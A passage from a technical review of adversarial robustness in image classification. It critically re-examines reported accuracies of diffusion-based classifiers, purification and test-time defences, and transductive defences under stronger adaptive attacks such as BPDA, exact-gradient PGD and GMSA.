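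The choice of η therefore depended partly on knowing ε in advance. But the same setting also worked in other tests, including ℓ∞ attacks of only 4/255 on Restricted ImageNet, which groups photographs into nine broad classes. RDC kept 58.40% accuracy there, compared with 56.64% for the best adversarially trained network, a lead of four or five images out of 256. Chen and colleagues did not report results for attacks larger than 8/255, which would be a harder test of the choice.

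### Exact gradients for one step only

The 75.67% was measured with BPDA, which replaced the optimisation with the identity when computing gradients. Exact gradients need second derivatives of the diffusion loss, and Chen and colleagues had enough memory for these only when the defence took one optimisation step. In that setting, RDC's accuracy was 69.53% under the exact attack and 69.92% under BPDA, a difference of two images. Chen and colleagues concluded that BPDA is strong enough.

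Wherever a pixel's correction reaches the limit, the output is the submitted value plus or minus η, so its derivative is exactly the identity, as BPDA assumes. If most pixels reach the limit, BPDA is nearly exact, but the paper does not report how many do. For the other pixels, each further step multiplies the derivative by another matrix of second derivatives, which BPDA leaves out.

Going from one step to five raised RDC's accuracy under BPDA from 69.92% to 75.67%, but nobody checked that rise with exact gradients. RDC's reported lead of 4.77 points (about 24 images) over the adversarially trained network depends on the rise, so the lead is uncertain. In the only test with exact gradients, RDC scored slightly below that network's 70.90%. Recomputing intermediate states, as MEFA does, should make the exact attack on five steps feasible.

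The other checks are less convincing than they look:

- One attack added the unconditional diffusion loss to the attacker's objective, with weights of 0, 1 and 10, and counted a success if any of the three worked. It left 77.54% accuracy, more than BPDA did, even though a weight of 0 is just an ordinary attack.
- An attack that imitated the class scores of an image from another class left 90.04%, which is above RDC's clean accuracy. It evidently failed to optimise anything useful.
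- Averaging gradients over one, five or ten random draws made no difference on 64 images. RDC's gradients vary little between draws, so this is expected and doesn't test BPDA's approximation.

### What happened to DiffPure

Such estimates can fall sharply under stronger attacks, as DiffPure's did. DiffPure adds noise to an image, removes it with a diffusion model in about a hundred steps, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. Its original evaluation gave 71.29% accuracy at 8/255. That evaluation computed gradients with the adjoint method, and *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) pointed out that the accuracy of these gradients depends on a numerical solver. *ADBM* (2024) used PGD with exact gradients averaged over many random draws and measured 45.83%. Chen and colleagues got 44.53% with a similar attack.

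In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) then found faults in the code that earlier attacks had used to compute supposedly exact gradients. Rounding could make the backward pass call the network at slightly different noise levels from the forward pass. For purifiers that steer the denoising towards the submitted image, such as GDMP, the code also omitted the gradient through the steering. Kassis et al. corrected these errors and reran AutoAttack on 256 CIFAR-10 images, purifying each attacked image ten times.

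| Purifier | Gradients | Majority of ten correct | All ten correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | BPDA | 72.27% | 32.81% |
| DiffPure | Exact | 39.45% | 17.19% |
| GDMP | BPDA | 53.52% | 27.73% |
| GDMP | Exact | 16.80% | 7.03% |

The last column matters if an attacker can resubmit an image, as with GBZ. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) had already criticised evaluations that miss this risk by purifying each image only once.

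Evaluating with BPDA overstated DiffPure's majority-vote accuracy by 33 points and GDMP's by 37. The error should be smaller for RDC, which takes five small steps instead of a hundred, but these results make the two-image difference at one step much less reassuring.

Attacks designed specifically for purifiers turned out to matter less than computing gradients correctly. *DiffAttack* (2023) adds losses at intermediate denoising steps, and *DiffHammer*, by Wang and colleagues, concentrates on the random purifications that are easiest to fool. Kassis and colleagues found that neither had a consistent advantage over the standard attack once the gradients were corrected. Under majority voting, DiffHammer fooled only three more images than the standard attack on DiffPure, and it did clearly worse on GDMP.

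They also optimised smooth changes that spread over neighbouring pixels, which the purifier's noise masks less easily. This attack limits a measure of perceived difference instead of a norm, so its results aren't comparable with those at 8/255. It left DiffPure with about 3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, even when the defence combined 128 purifications by vote.

For RDC, the disagreement about why purification fails matters more than any of these figures. Chen and colleagues observed that attacks on DiffPure did not make it produce an image of another class. Instead, some of the perturbation survived and caused the ordinary classifier to misclassify the image. When they replaced that classifier with a diffusion classifier, robust accuracy rose from 53.52% to 69.92% in one comparison. Kassis and colleagues argue that exact gradients turn the attack on the diffusion model itself and steer what it generates.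 Their theorem describes this as changing the model's weights, although the weights stay fixed and only the input changes. If the diffusion model is the weak point, RDC is exposed too, because it consists only of a diffusion model. The experiments behind the *DiffBreak* figures attack purifiers, so the obvious test would be to run the same corrected code against RDC.

### The ideal classifier that scores 100%

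Chen and colleagues also worked out what a perfect diffusion classifier would do. For a finite set of images, the lowest possible diffusion loss comes from a model whose restoration $\hat{x}_y$ is a weighted average of the stored images of class $y$. The weights favour images that could plausibly have produced the noisy input $x_t$:

$$\hat{x}_y = \sum_{x^{(i)} \in D_y} s_i\,x^{(i)}, \qquad s_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\|x_t-\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x^{(i)}\|_2^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\right).$$

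The classifier compares $x$ with these averages, much like a nearest-neighbour classifier with soft boundaries. Under AutoAttack, it labelled every image correctly at both usual perturbation budgets, while the real diffusion classifier labelled 35.94% and 76.95% correctly.

Chen and colleagues take the gap as evidence that better density estimates would bring robustness, but the ideal model's stored images include the test set with its labels. An attacked photograph is within 8/255 of its stored original, while the closest training images with different labels are about 54/255 apart, so the original is easy to find. The 100% result confirms that the attack leaves enough information to identify the image, but it is weak evidence about how a model should treat photographs it has never seen. An ideal model that stored only the training images would have been a more useful comparison, though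 probably a poor classifier because it relies on pixel distance.

### A certified version

*Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) proves a robustness guarantee for the diffusion classifier without the optimisation step. Like the guarantee for ABS, it doesn't depend on how strong the attacks are. The diffusion loss averages over Gaussian noise, so the class probabilities can change only gradually as the image changes. Dividing the gap between the top two probabilities by their fastest possible rate of change gives an ℓ2 radius within which the prediction can't change. The average certified radius was 0.156. Even a completely confident prediction can't be certified beyond 0.39, which is below the usual perturbation limit of 0.5.

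Randomised smoothing gives larger radii. It classifies many noisy copies of the image and takes a vote. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the winning label gets at least a share $p_A$ of the votes and every other label at most $p_B$, the safe radius is

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and a 90% to 10% vote, for instance, $R$ is 0.64. The shares come from a finite number of samples, so the guarantee holds with high probability and not with certainty.

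The original diffusion classifier is designed for clean images. Chen and colleagues therefore derived an ELBO for noisy images, which lets the same pretrained model classify the noisy copies. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 91.2%. The classifier was correct and certified for 82.2% of images at a radius of 0.25, 70.7% at 0.5 and 54.5% at 0.75, four to six percentage points above the previous best at each radius.

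No future attack can lower these figures, but they apply to a smoothed classifier, not to RDC, and cover only small ℓ2 changes. The usual ℓ∞ budget allows ℓ2 changes more than twice the largest of these radii.

### CausalDiff

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CausalDiff*, combine input optimisation with a search for latent codes. Their model has a code $s$ that determines the label and a code $z$ that affects only the image:

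$$p(x,y,s,z) = p(s)\,p(z)\,p(y|s)\,p(x|s,z).$$

For a picture of a horse, the code $s$ should describe what makes it a horse, and the code $z$ should describe things like its colour and the background. A diffusion model generates the image from both codes. Training rewards codes that reproduce the image, rewards an $s$ that predicts the label, and penalises any information that $s$ and $z$ share.

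In deep CAMA's causal graph, the label is a cause of the image and M is reserved for tampering, whereas in CausalDiff's the label is an effect of $s$ and no variable represents tampering. CausalDiff is meant to capture a perturbation in $z$, where it can't influence the label. CausalDiff also has a label decoder, and without $z$ it would have the same structure as GBZ, the deep Bayes classifier that Tramèr and colleagues broke by exploiting its label decoder.

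Deep CAMA adapts by updating the weights attached to M and then scores every label, whereas CausalDiff keeps its weights fixed and processes each image separately. CausalDiff first takes five purification steps like RDC's, using only the 50 lowest noise levels. It then takes ten steps to refine an encoder's estimates of $s$ and $z$, looking for the values that best explain the purified image. A classifier predicts the label from $s$ alone.

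On CIFAR-10, CausalDiff had 90.23% clean accuracy, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 83.01% in ℓ∞ and 86.33% in ℓ2. The ℓ∞ figure fell to 69.14% without purification and to 74.61% when purification was followed by an ordinary classifier. Neither ablation isolates the effect of searching for $s$, because Zhang and colleagues don't report a version that classifies the encoder's initial estimate of $s$. On CIFAR-100, CausalDiff's clean accuracy was 65.62%, compared with 80.47% for RDC, but its accuracy under attack was three points higher.

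Zhang and colleagues state that their white-box attacks backpropagate through the whole pipeline, which would be a stricter test than RDC had. They don't explain how they handled the second derivatives, which PyTorch drops by default, and they mention averaging over random draws only for a separate BPDA attack. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) questions whether AutoAttack is reliable for randomised purifiers, and uses PGD with averaged exact gradients instead. The CausalDiff comparison also lists DiffPure at 53.12%, which is higher than its accuracy under the later exact attacks. The 83.01% may well be too high for the same reasons.

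The comparison includes deep CAMA, apparently without finetuning. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 32.19%, which AutoAttack reduced to 3.38% in ℓ∞ and 5.53% in ℓ2. Ness and colleagues had measured an average accuracy of 23.3% across seven weaker attacks, so most of the robustness they found on photographs seems to have depended on the attacks being weak.

### Adversarial training in 2026

Diffusion models have also helped improve adversarial training. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, trained a classifier on 50 million generated images and encouraged its internal features to resemble those of a diffusion model. On CIFAR-10, it reached 95.13% clean accuracy and 72.03% under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 94.35% and 71.31% without feature matching. The network that Bartoldson and colleagues examined in 2024 was slightly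 more robust, at 73.71%. On ImageNet, Huang, Chen and Lin's most robust classifier had 76.30% clean accuracy and 56.42% accuracy under attack at 4/255.

The reported accuracies of RDC (75.67%) and CausalDiff (83.01%) are higher than those of adversarially trained networks, but they are harder to verify. An adversarially trained network classifies in one pass, so an attacker can easily compute exact gradients and a standard attack is a meaningful test. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, excludes defences that use randomness or optimisation at test time because, as Huang and colleagues note, adaptive attacks often break them and testing them properly takes a lot of compute.

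The case for diffusion classifiers is stronger when the defender doesn't know what kind of attack to expect. Adversarial training for one norm transfers imperfectly to the other and hardly at all to StAdv, whereas RDC did well against all three. Even if its ℓ∞ accuracy were overstated by 20 points, RDC would still have the best average in the table among methods that use no ordinary classifier. Its advantage over the adversarially trained networks depends almost entirely on its accuracy against StAdv, which is the result that most needs checking.

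An alternative that takes less compute is to use only the diffusion model's features. In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025) trained small classifiers on features from a frozen diffusion model, without adversarial training. Their best accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 was 56%. The same classifier's accuracy was only 44.38% under APGD, an improved form of PGD that AutoAttack normally includes, so 56% can't be a reliable worst case. Huang and colleagues found that the method's robust accuracy drops substantially when the attack averages over the random noise.

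## Nine test-time defences re-evaluated with attacks designed for them

Croce and colleagues attacked nine published test-time defences, each with a method suited to the way it adapts. All nine were less robust than originally reported. The study applies to generative classifiers only by analogy, because most of the nine defences adapt a discriminative classifier. The exception purifies images with a generative model but still uses a discriminative network to make the prediction.

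Seven of the defences purify the input. The other two count as model adaptation, although neither changes any weights at test time. One adds offsets to the network's activations, and the other computes a layer's output by solving a differential equation. So none of the nine finetunes the way deep CAMA does. But like deep CAMA, they run an iterative procedure between the submitted image and the prediction, which is the main difficulty for an attacker.

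The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255, except for closed-loop control, where the budget is 2/255. The "unadapted" column shows the accuracy of the same network without the defence, and the last column compares the time each takes to classify an image.

| Defence | What it does at test time | Reported | Re-evaluated | Unadapted | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | Solves a differential equation in one layer | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
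| Closed-loop control | Adds offsets to activations | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| HD | Moves the image to raise the loss summed over all classes | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Anti-adversary | Moves the image to raise confidence in the predicted class | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Self-supervised purification | Makes the outputs for two altered copies agree | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
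| ATLD+ | Takes one step towards what a second network considers clean | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| AID-purifier | Takes ten such steps | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Contrastive purification | Lowers a self-supervised loss that compares altered views | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Score-based purification | Adds noise, then follows a learned denoising direction | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

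Comparing each defence's re-evaluated accuracy with that of the same network without adaptation is more informative than comparing it with the original claim. None of the five defences built on an already robust network improved that network's accuracy under attack. The other four raised it by between 3.7 points (self-supervised purification) and 33.7 points (score-based purification), but remained far below an ordinary adversarially trained network.

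### Closed-loop control

Closed-loop control assumes that an attack corrupts a network's activations increasingly from layer to layer. It projects each layer's activations onto the low-dimensional subspace where the activations of clean images mostly lie and treats the distance from that subspace as an error. Gradient descent then chooses offsets $u$ that reduce the error in all layers, and the network predicts with the offsets added.

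The original paper claimed 50% accuracy at a perturbation size of 2/255 and 11% at the usual 8/255. No pretrained models were available and some settings were undocumented, so Croce and colleagues trained their own models. They measured 34.5% accuracy under a static attack, with PGD examples computed on the unadapted network. The table lists this figure as "reported".

The defence's inventors had argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible, because it would have to push the offsets towards zero and because the gradient of the optimisation was too hard to compute. But an attack can succeed with any offsets that leave the prediction wrong, and it can do without part of the gradient. If $u^*(x)$ stands for the offsets that the defence chooses for image $x$, the chain rule gives

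$$\frac{dL}{dx} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial L}{\partial u^*}\,\frac{\partial u^*}{\partial x}.$$

The attack drops the second term, which describes how a change to the image changes the offsets and would require differentiating through the optimisation. At each step, the attack runs the real defence to recompute the offsets, treats them as constants, and backpropagates through the final prediction. This is a form of BPDA. With this gradient, the same 20-step PGD attack reduced accuracy from 34.5% to 9.5%, and APGD reduced it to 5.6%.

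### Self-supervised purification

Self-supervised purification alters an image in two random ways and measures how much the network's two outputs differ. It corrects the image with five gradient steps to make the outputs agree, repeats this under eleven different limits on the correction, and keeps the result with the lowest disagreement. This requires 110 forward and backward passes before the prediction.

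The 51.02% came from FGSM examples computed on the unadapted network. In the original evaluation, FGSM was often stronger than PGD, which should not happen if both attacks work properly.

Instead of using the classifier's gradient only at the final purified image, Croce and colleagues averaged it over the images $x_1,\dots,x_T$ that the purifier passes through on the way:

$$g = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla L(f(x_t),y).$$

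The attack then pushes the whole path towards misclassification, so its success depends less on exactly where the purifier stops. This probably matters more here than elsewhere, because a small change to the image can change which of the eleven results the defence keeps. Accuracy was 3.7% after 1,000 attack steps. The researchers do not separate the effect of averaging from the effect of running such a long attack, so averaging may explain only part of the attack's success.

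### Score-based purification

The generative model in score-based purification is a network $s(x)$ trained to output the direction in which the log-density of images rises. The defence adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.25, about eight times the attacker's budget per pixel, and then takes ten steps

$$x_i = x_{i-1} + \alpha_{i-1}\,s(x_{i-1}).$$

It does this for ten noisy copies of the image and averages the classifier's probabilities.

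The strongest attack in the original paper used EoT and replaced the purification with the identity in the backward pass. This approximation was unnecessary because $s$ outputs the direction, so purification consists only of forward passes through a network. Each step has the derivative $I + \alpha_{i-1}\,\partial s/\partial x$, which ordinary backpropagation handles without the second derivatives that RDC needs.

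Croce and colleagues differentiated through all ten steps of the defence and averaged over 200 random draws. Their attack reduced accuracy from 86.9% on clean images to 33.7%. They left the step sizes $\alpha$ out of the gradient, but including them made no difference. The attack ran for only ten APGD steps, so a longer one might reduce accuracy further. Even so, this defence improved more on its unadapted network than any of the others did.

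### When the library returns the original image

Several of the inflated results arose because AutoAttack by default returns the original image if the attack fails or if the network had already mislabelled it. This doesn't affect the results when the researcher tests the same network that AutoAttack attacked, but it distorts a transfer test, in which the researcher computes examples on the unadapted network and then submits them to the defence.

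SODEF shows how large the effect can be. AutoAttack failed to fool SODEF's unadapted network on 53.9% of the images and left those images unchanged, so more than half of the supposed adversarial examples were clean. SODEF classified 60.9% of the whole set correctly, an apparent gain of seven points. Croce and colleagues then ran APGD and kept the highest-loss perturbation for every image, whether or not it changed the predicted label. On those images SODEF's accuracy was 52.2%, slightly worse than the network without it.

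AutoAttack is also not designed to increase the network's confidence in a wrong label once it has found one. The image may therefore lie just across the decision boundary, where a small correction can return it to the correct side.

The same default raised HD's accuracy from 65.9% to 69.2% and that of contrastive purification from 63.9% to 67.0%. In the original evaluation of contrastive purification, AutoAttack had looked weaker than both plain PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which was a warning sign because AutoAttack is usually the stronger attack.

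### Defences that weakened a robust model

Four defences lowered the accuracy of a network that was already robust. AID-purifier lowered it most, by 5.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.1 on CIFAR-100. The other three lowered it by between 1 and 2 points, or 10 to 20 images if the test used 1,000. SODEF's loss is more convincing than its size suggests, because it also appeared under ℓ2 attacks and with a larger network. HD weakened one of the three networks it was tried on and barely affected the other two.

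A correction can do harm because it gives the attacker a second way to move the image. HD can change each pixel by up to 8/255, the same limit as the attacker's. An image that is still classified correctly after an attack often lies close to the decision boundary, and the defence's own change can move it to the wrong side.

AID-purifier did help on SVHN, where the unadapted network had only 10.5% accuracy under attack. With purification, accuracy was 62.0% under transferred attacks, 29.1% under a direct attack and 25.0% when that attack ran for longer. Standard adversarial training alone gives more than 40% on the same task.

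The anti-adversary defence neither helped nor hurt, which follows from its design. It takes the network's predicted label and moves the image to make the network more confident in that label, so the label stays the same except in rare numerical accidents. The defence does weaken attacks that use gradients or scores, because confidence near 100% everywhere flattens the loss. Under RayS, which ignores confidence, accuracy was 66.6% with and without the defence. Under transferred APGD examples it was 63.7% in both cases, so the figure in the table is a little high.

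### The recommended checks, applied to deep CAMA

Croce and colleagues end their paper with six recommendations for testing defences that optimise at test time. The table compares them with the attacks on images in *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks*.

| Recommended check | Reported for deep CAMA | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer attacks from the unadapted model and from other models, keeping failed perturbations | FGSM and PGD examples from the model before finetuning | Examples from other networks |
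| Compare the model with and without adaptation under black-box attacks | None | A score-based attack such as Square and a decision-based one such as RayS |
| Run a strong white-box attack on the full defence | None | APGD with several losses and restarts, including the finetuning |
| If gradients fail, try several approximations with BPDA | None | Any approximation of the finetuning step |
| Average over the randomness, or fix the seed at each attack step | None described | Either one, for the draws of m and z |
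| Design an attack for this defence and confirm that it beats the static ones | None | Any attack that anticipates the finetuning |

Deep CAMA partly meets the first check and none of the others. The checklist appeared two years after the model, but BPDA and EoT were already available. The error with unperturbed images probably does not affect deep CAMA, because the PGD attack in CleverHans returns its last perturbed image whether or not the label has changed.

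The three worked cases suggest how to fill the gaps. The attack on closed-loop control applies almost directly, with the finetuned weights in place of the offsets. The attacker finetunes on the current images, holds the new weights constant, takes one PGD step on every image, and finetunes again. If the result depends too much on where finetuning stops, the attacker can save the weights at several points during finetuning and average the gradients over them, as in the attack on self-supervised purification. Differentiating through the weight updates would be the strictest test.

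Limited compute is a weaker excuse for skipping an adaptive attack on deep CAMA than on most purifiers, because one round of finetuning would be enough for an attack step on all 10,000 MNIST digits. A 40-step attack would need about 40 rounds. Black-box attacks would need even less compute once the defender has stopped updating the weights.

The researchers also recommend weighing any gain in robustness against the extra computation. The CAMA paper gives no timings for the finetuning.

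### Exact gradients through longer loops

Later re-evaluations have mostly confirmed the warning that BPDA becomes less reliable as the loop gets longer. The largest fall in accuracy comes from *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, by Du, Hill and Cai. They attacked a purifier that takes 1,500 noisy steps towards images with higher probability under an energy-based model, another kind of density model. Hill had introduced this defence in 2021, with a reported accuracy of 54.90% under BPDA.

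Ordinary backpropagation ran out of memory after 150 steps. Recomputing the intermediate images made it possible to cover all 1,500, though each step took about twice as long. The team retrained the energy model with a smoother activation function to make the gradients well behaved, so the fairest comparison is between attacks on the retrained model, where BPDA left 49.80% accuracy and an attack using exact gradients left 6.08%.

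On 510 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, DiffPure's accuracy also fell sharply, from 86.08% under BPDA to 41.76% under exact gradients. The 41.76% is close to the majority-vote figure that Kassis and colleagues measured, and to the earlier estimates of about 46% that *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, DiffPure kept 77.65% accuracy under exact gradients. An undefended network would keep almost none at either budget, so DiffPure does protect against attacks of these sizes, though much less than first reported.

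Some of the remaining disagreement is about how to measure accuracy. Du, Hill and Cai repeated one evaluation of DiffPure three times on the same 60 images. Accuracy ranged from 48% to 58% with a single random purification per image, and from 55% to 58% with 50. Stopping an attack as soon as one random purification fails can also make the attack look stronger than it is. DiffAttack's inventors had reported 46.88% accuracy under their attack, but Du, Hill and Cai measured 61.57% when they checked the finished images with 50 fresh purifications.

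A stricter measure of accuracy is appropriate when an attacker can resubmit an image. *Keep It Real* (2025) uses a worst-case measure in a small test of a diffusion purifier, attacked with gradients through the entire defence. After 100 steps, accuracy fell to 14.1% on 64 images that the defence had initially classified correctly. The attack took two days on two A100 GPUs, which helps to explain why such tests are rare and small.

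Evaluations reported to use exact gradients can also overstate robustness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* differentiated through all of DiffPure and reported 62.11% accuracy under attack. Kassis and colleagues lowered this to 48.05% with corrected code and only ten attack steps.

MimicDiffusion is a more extreme case. It generates a new image from pure noise and uses the submitted image only as guidance. An attacker can affect the result only through that guidance, and computing its gradient requires second derivatives that software omits by default. The original attack therefore had almost no information to work with, and accuracy appeared to be 92.67%. With the missing derivatives restored, a majority vote over 128 purifications classified 25.78% of the images correctly, and only 2.73% were classified correctly in every one of the 128.

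### A small gain that survived

In *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, Kulkarni and Weng (2024) report a gain for a newer defence under the recommended protocol. They observed that successful attacks move activity from the neurons most important to the true class to those important to another class. Their defence makes a provisional prediction from several noisy copies of the image, then runs the network again, keeping in one late layer only the neurons that matter most to the predicted class.

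The defence raised the RobustBench networks' accuracy under standard attacks by an average of 2.6 points on CIFAR-10, 4.9 on CIFAR-100 and 2.8 on ImageNet. Against an ensemble of adaptive attacks designed to exploit its weaknesses, the average gain was 1.5 points. The defence roughly doubled inference time.

That result is modest and comes from the defence's inventors, but it is more credible than most of the larger claims because the defence involves no optimisation loop, and Kulkarni and Weng deliberately let gradients pass from the second run of the network back to the first. They also added the noisy copies because they saw that an attacker could otherwise transfer examples from the unadapted network and spoil the provisional prediction.

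### Static attacks on newer defences

Many recent defences protect CLIP, and their main evaluations often repeat the older mistake. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) computes PGD examples on CLIP alone, then tests each defence on them, and calls this the standard white-box setting. The justification is that an attacker may know the public model but not the defence. That scenario is reasonable to test, but it provides little evidence of how well a defence works against an attacker who knows about it.

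*ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) reports some of the largest gains. The defence flips and rotates an image, measures how CLIP's internal representation shifts, and uses the average shift to correct the representation. Under ten-step PGD at 4/255, average accuracy over 13 datasets rose from 0.11% to 80.94%, well above CLIP's 62.57% on clean images. On CIFAR-100, the defence labelled 86.27% of attacked images correctly but only 52.65% of clean ones.

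An attack should not make images easier to classify. PGD uses the true label to choose its direction, so the perturbation contains information about that label. A defence that detects and reverses that direction can recover labels that CLIP would have missed on the clean image. The negative weight in the two-feature example worked for the same reason. Su and Balogh recognise this as a flaw in untargeted gradient attacks. They report that their defence still does best when the attack avoids the flaw, and that it keeps "nontrivial robustness" against adaptive attacks. Those tests are better evidence for the method than the 80.94% figure.

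Two of the nine defences are also still used as baselines. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) lists robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 78.5% for the anti-adversary defence, 40.5% for HD and 1.1% for CLIP alone. If the anti-adversary step leaves the predicted label unchanged, it cannot correct images that CLIP already mislabels. Its gain over CLIP alone therefore means either that the attack failed to find those images once the defence was in place, or that the version for CLIP behaves differently from the original.

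*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) is more careful, claiming robustness only to transferred attacks. Its method, SAFER, combines predictions from randomly altered views of each input and can be added to Tent, which updates a network during testing to make its predictions more confident. Tent with SAFER kept 73.10% and 73.31% accuracy under two kinds of transferred attack. Averaging the attacker's gradients over up to eight of SAFER's random views left only a small advantage over plain Tent.

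## Defences that retrain on the test batch, and attacks on the retraining

Deep CAMA updates its weights on a whole set of test images, so every image an attacker submits can affect how the model labels the others. This is called transductive learning, in which a model learns from the same unlabelled inputs it then has to label. An inductive classifier is fixed before the inputs arrive. Jiefeng Chen (not the Chen behind the diffusion classifiers) led two 2021 studies that worked out how to attack transductive defences, *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning* (Chen, Guo and colleagues) and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* (Chen, Wu and colleagues).

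### The order of moves

One round goes as follows:

1. The defender trains a base model $F$ on labelled data $D$.
2. The attacker takes a clean test set $V$, changes each image within the budget, and submits the changed images $U'$ without their labels.
3. The defender runs an update procedure Γ on them, which produces a new model $F^* = \Gamma(F, D, U')$.
4. The new model labels the images in $U'$, and its accuracy on them is the robust accuracy.

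The attacker knows $F$, $D$ and Γ. The only secret is the defender's private randomness, such as random starting weights, which the defender draws after the attacker has moved. Deep CAMA's MNIST test followed this order, but its attacker ignored step 3.

An attacker who takes step 3 into account has to solve a two-level problem:

$$\max_{V' \in N(V)} L_a(F^*, V') \quad \text{subject to} \quad F^* \in \arg\min_F L_d(F, D, U').$$

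Here $V'$ is $U'$ with the true labels attached, $N(V)$ contains every version of the test set within the budget, $L_a$ is the attacker's loss, and $L_d$ is the defender's loss. For deep CAMA, $L_d$ would be the negative of the finetuning objective, and only the networks attached to M would change.

The images appear at both levels, which is the main difference from an ordinary attack. Write θ* for the updated weights and let $L_a$ be the sum of the losses ℓ on the individual images. The gradient for image $x_i$ is then

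$$\frac{dL_a}{dx_i} = \frac{\partial \ell(\theta^*, x_i)}{\partial x_i} + \sum_j \frac{\partial \ell(\theta^*, x_j)}{\partial \theta^*}\,\frac{\partial \theta^*}{\partial x_i}.$$

PGD against a fixed model uses only the first term. The sum describes how changing one image alters the weights and, through them, the loss on every image in the batch. Computing the sum requires differentiating through a training run, so Chen and colleagues looked for attacks that avoid this step.

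### The Greedy Model Space Attack

Their simplest attempt, the Fixed Point Attack, repeatedly attacks the current model and then runs the defender's update on the resulting images to get the next model to attack. It resembles the attack that worked on closed-loop control. Its weakness is that images that fool the current model may not fool the model the defender then trains on them.

Suppose a defender can rely on either of two features and drops whichever one looks corrupted in the current batch. If the attacker corrupts the first feature, the defender switches to the second, and if the attacker then corrupts only the second, the defender switches back. Attacking one feature at a time therefore fails, but corrupting both at once would work.

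The Greedy Model Space Attack (GMSA) uses this idea. Adversarial examples often transfer between models, so a perturbation that fools many versions of the defender's model will probably fool the next version too. The attack has five steps:

1. Run PGD against the base model to get a first set of attacked images.
2. Simulate the defender's update on those images and add the resulting model to a collection that also includes the base model.
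3. Run PGD again from the clean images, this time against the whole collection. GMSA-AVG raises the average loss over the models, while GMSA-MIN raises the loss of whichever model is least fooled.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, usually until there have been ten rounds of PGD, and simulate the update on the last set too.
5. Submit the set of images that did the most damage to the model trained on it.

Each round attacks one more model than the last, so ten rounds take 55 gradient computations per PGD step, compared with ten for the Fixed Point Attack. Both attacks need ten runs of the defender's update.

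### Results for three defences

Chen and colleagues tested these attacks on several defences. For each input, runtime masking and cleansing (RMC) finds the 1,024 most similar examples in a store of clean and adversarial training images and finetunes the network on them. DENT adjusts the scale and shift parameters in a network's normalisation layers to make its predictions more confident. DANN, which the team borrowed from domain adaptation, trains a new network from scratch on the labelled data and the test batch, and pushes it to produce features that don't reveal which of the two an image came from.

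The table uses ℓ∞ budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The static attack is AutoAttack computed on a fixed model. The last column gives the lowest accuracy in the study's main comparison, where the attacker could not choose the order of the images.

| Defence | Dataset | Clean | Attacked, no adaptation | Static attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMC, ordinary network | MNIST | 99.0% | 0.0% | 97.7% | 0.5% |
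| RMC, ordinary network | CIFAR-10 | 93.1% | 0.0% | 94.2% | 8.0% |
| RMC, adversarially trained | MNIST | 97.0% | 87.7% | 95.7% | 58.8% |
| RMC, adversarially trained | CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 44.3% | 77.9% | 39.6% |
| DENT, best of seven networks | CIFAR-10 | 86.1% | 58.0% | 64.4% | 59.3% |
| DANN | MNIST | 99.3% | 0.0% | 97.6% | 6.2% |
| DANN | CIFAR-10 | 89.6% | 0.0% | 66.6% | 5.5% |

All three defences appear useful under the static attack, but almost all of the benefit disappears under the strongest attack. RMC even weakened the networks that were already robust. DENT's originally reported gains exceeded 20 points, but in this test on 1,000 images, its effect across the seven networks ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 2.4.

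Simpler attacks than GMSA were sometimes enough. PGD examples computed on the unadapted network left DENT with 59.5% accuracy, as long as the attacker kept the perturbation that gave the most confident wrong answer. AutoAttack left higher accuracy, probably because it isn't designed to find confident mistakes. The Fixed Point Attack was enough against RMC with an ordinary network. Against DANN on MNIST, however, it left 96.8% accuracy while GMSA-MIN left 6.2%, so testing with the Fixed Point Attack alone would have made DANN look robust.

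Chen and colleagues also broke URejectron, which rejects inputs that a second network can distinguish from the training data. On traffic signs, it rejected transferred PGD examples but accepted those made with the Carlini–Wagner attack. It also rejected every image in a slightly brightened set, although the classifier labelled 98.9% of them correctly.

### Retraining with fresh randomness

One defence, transductive adversarial training, held up. The defender waits for the batch and then adversarially trains a new network from scratch with fresh random numbers, so the attacker can only train similar networks and hope that the perturbations transfer. Chen and colleagues attacked ten such networks together and tested the resulting images on an eleventh. Its accuracy was 94.3% on MNIST, compared with 86.6% for a fixed adversarially trained network under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10 it was 54.1%, compared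 with 45.3%.

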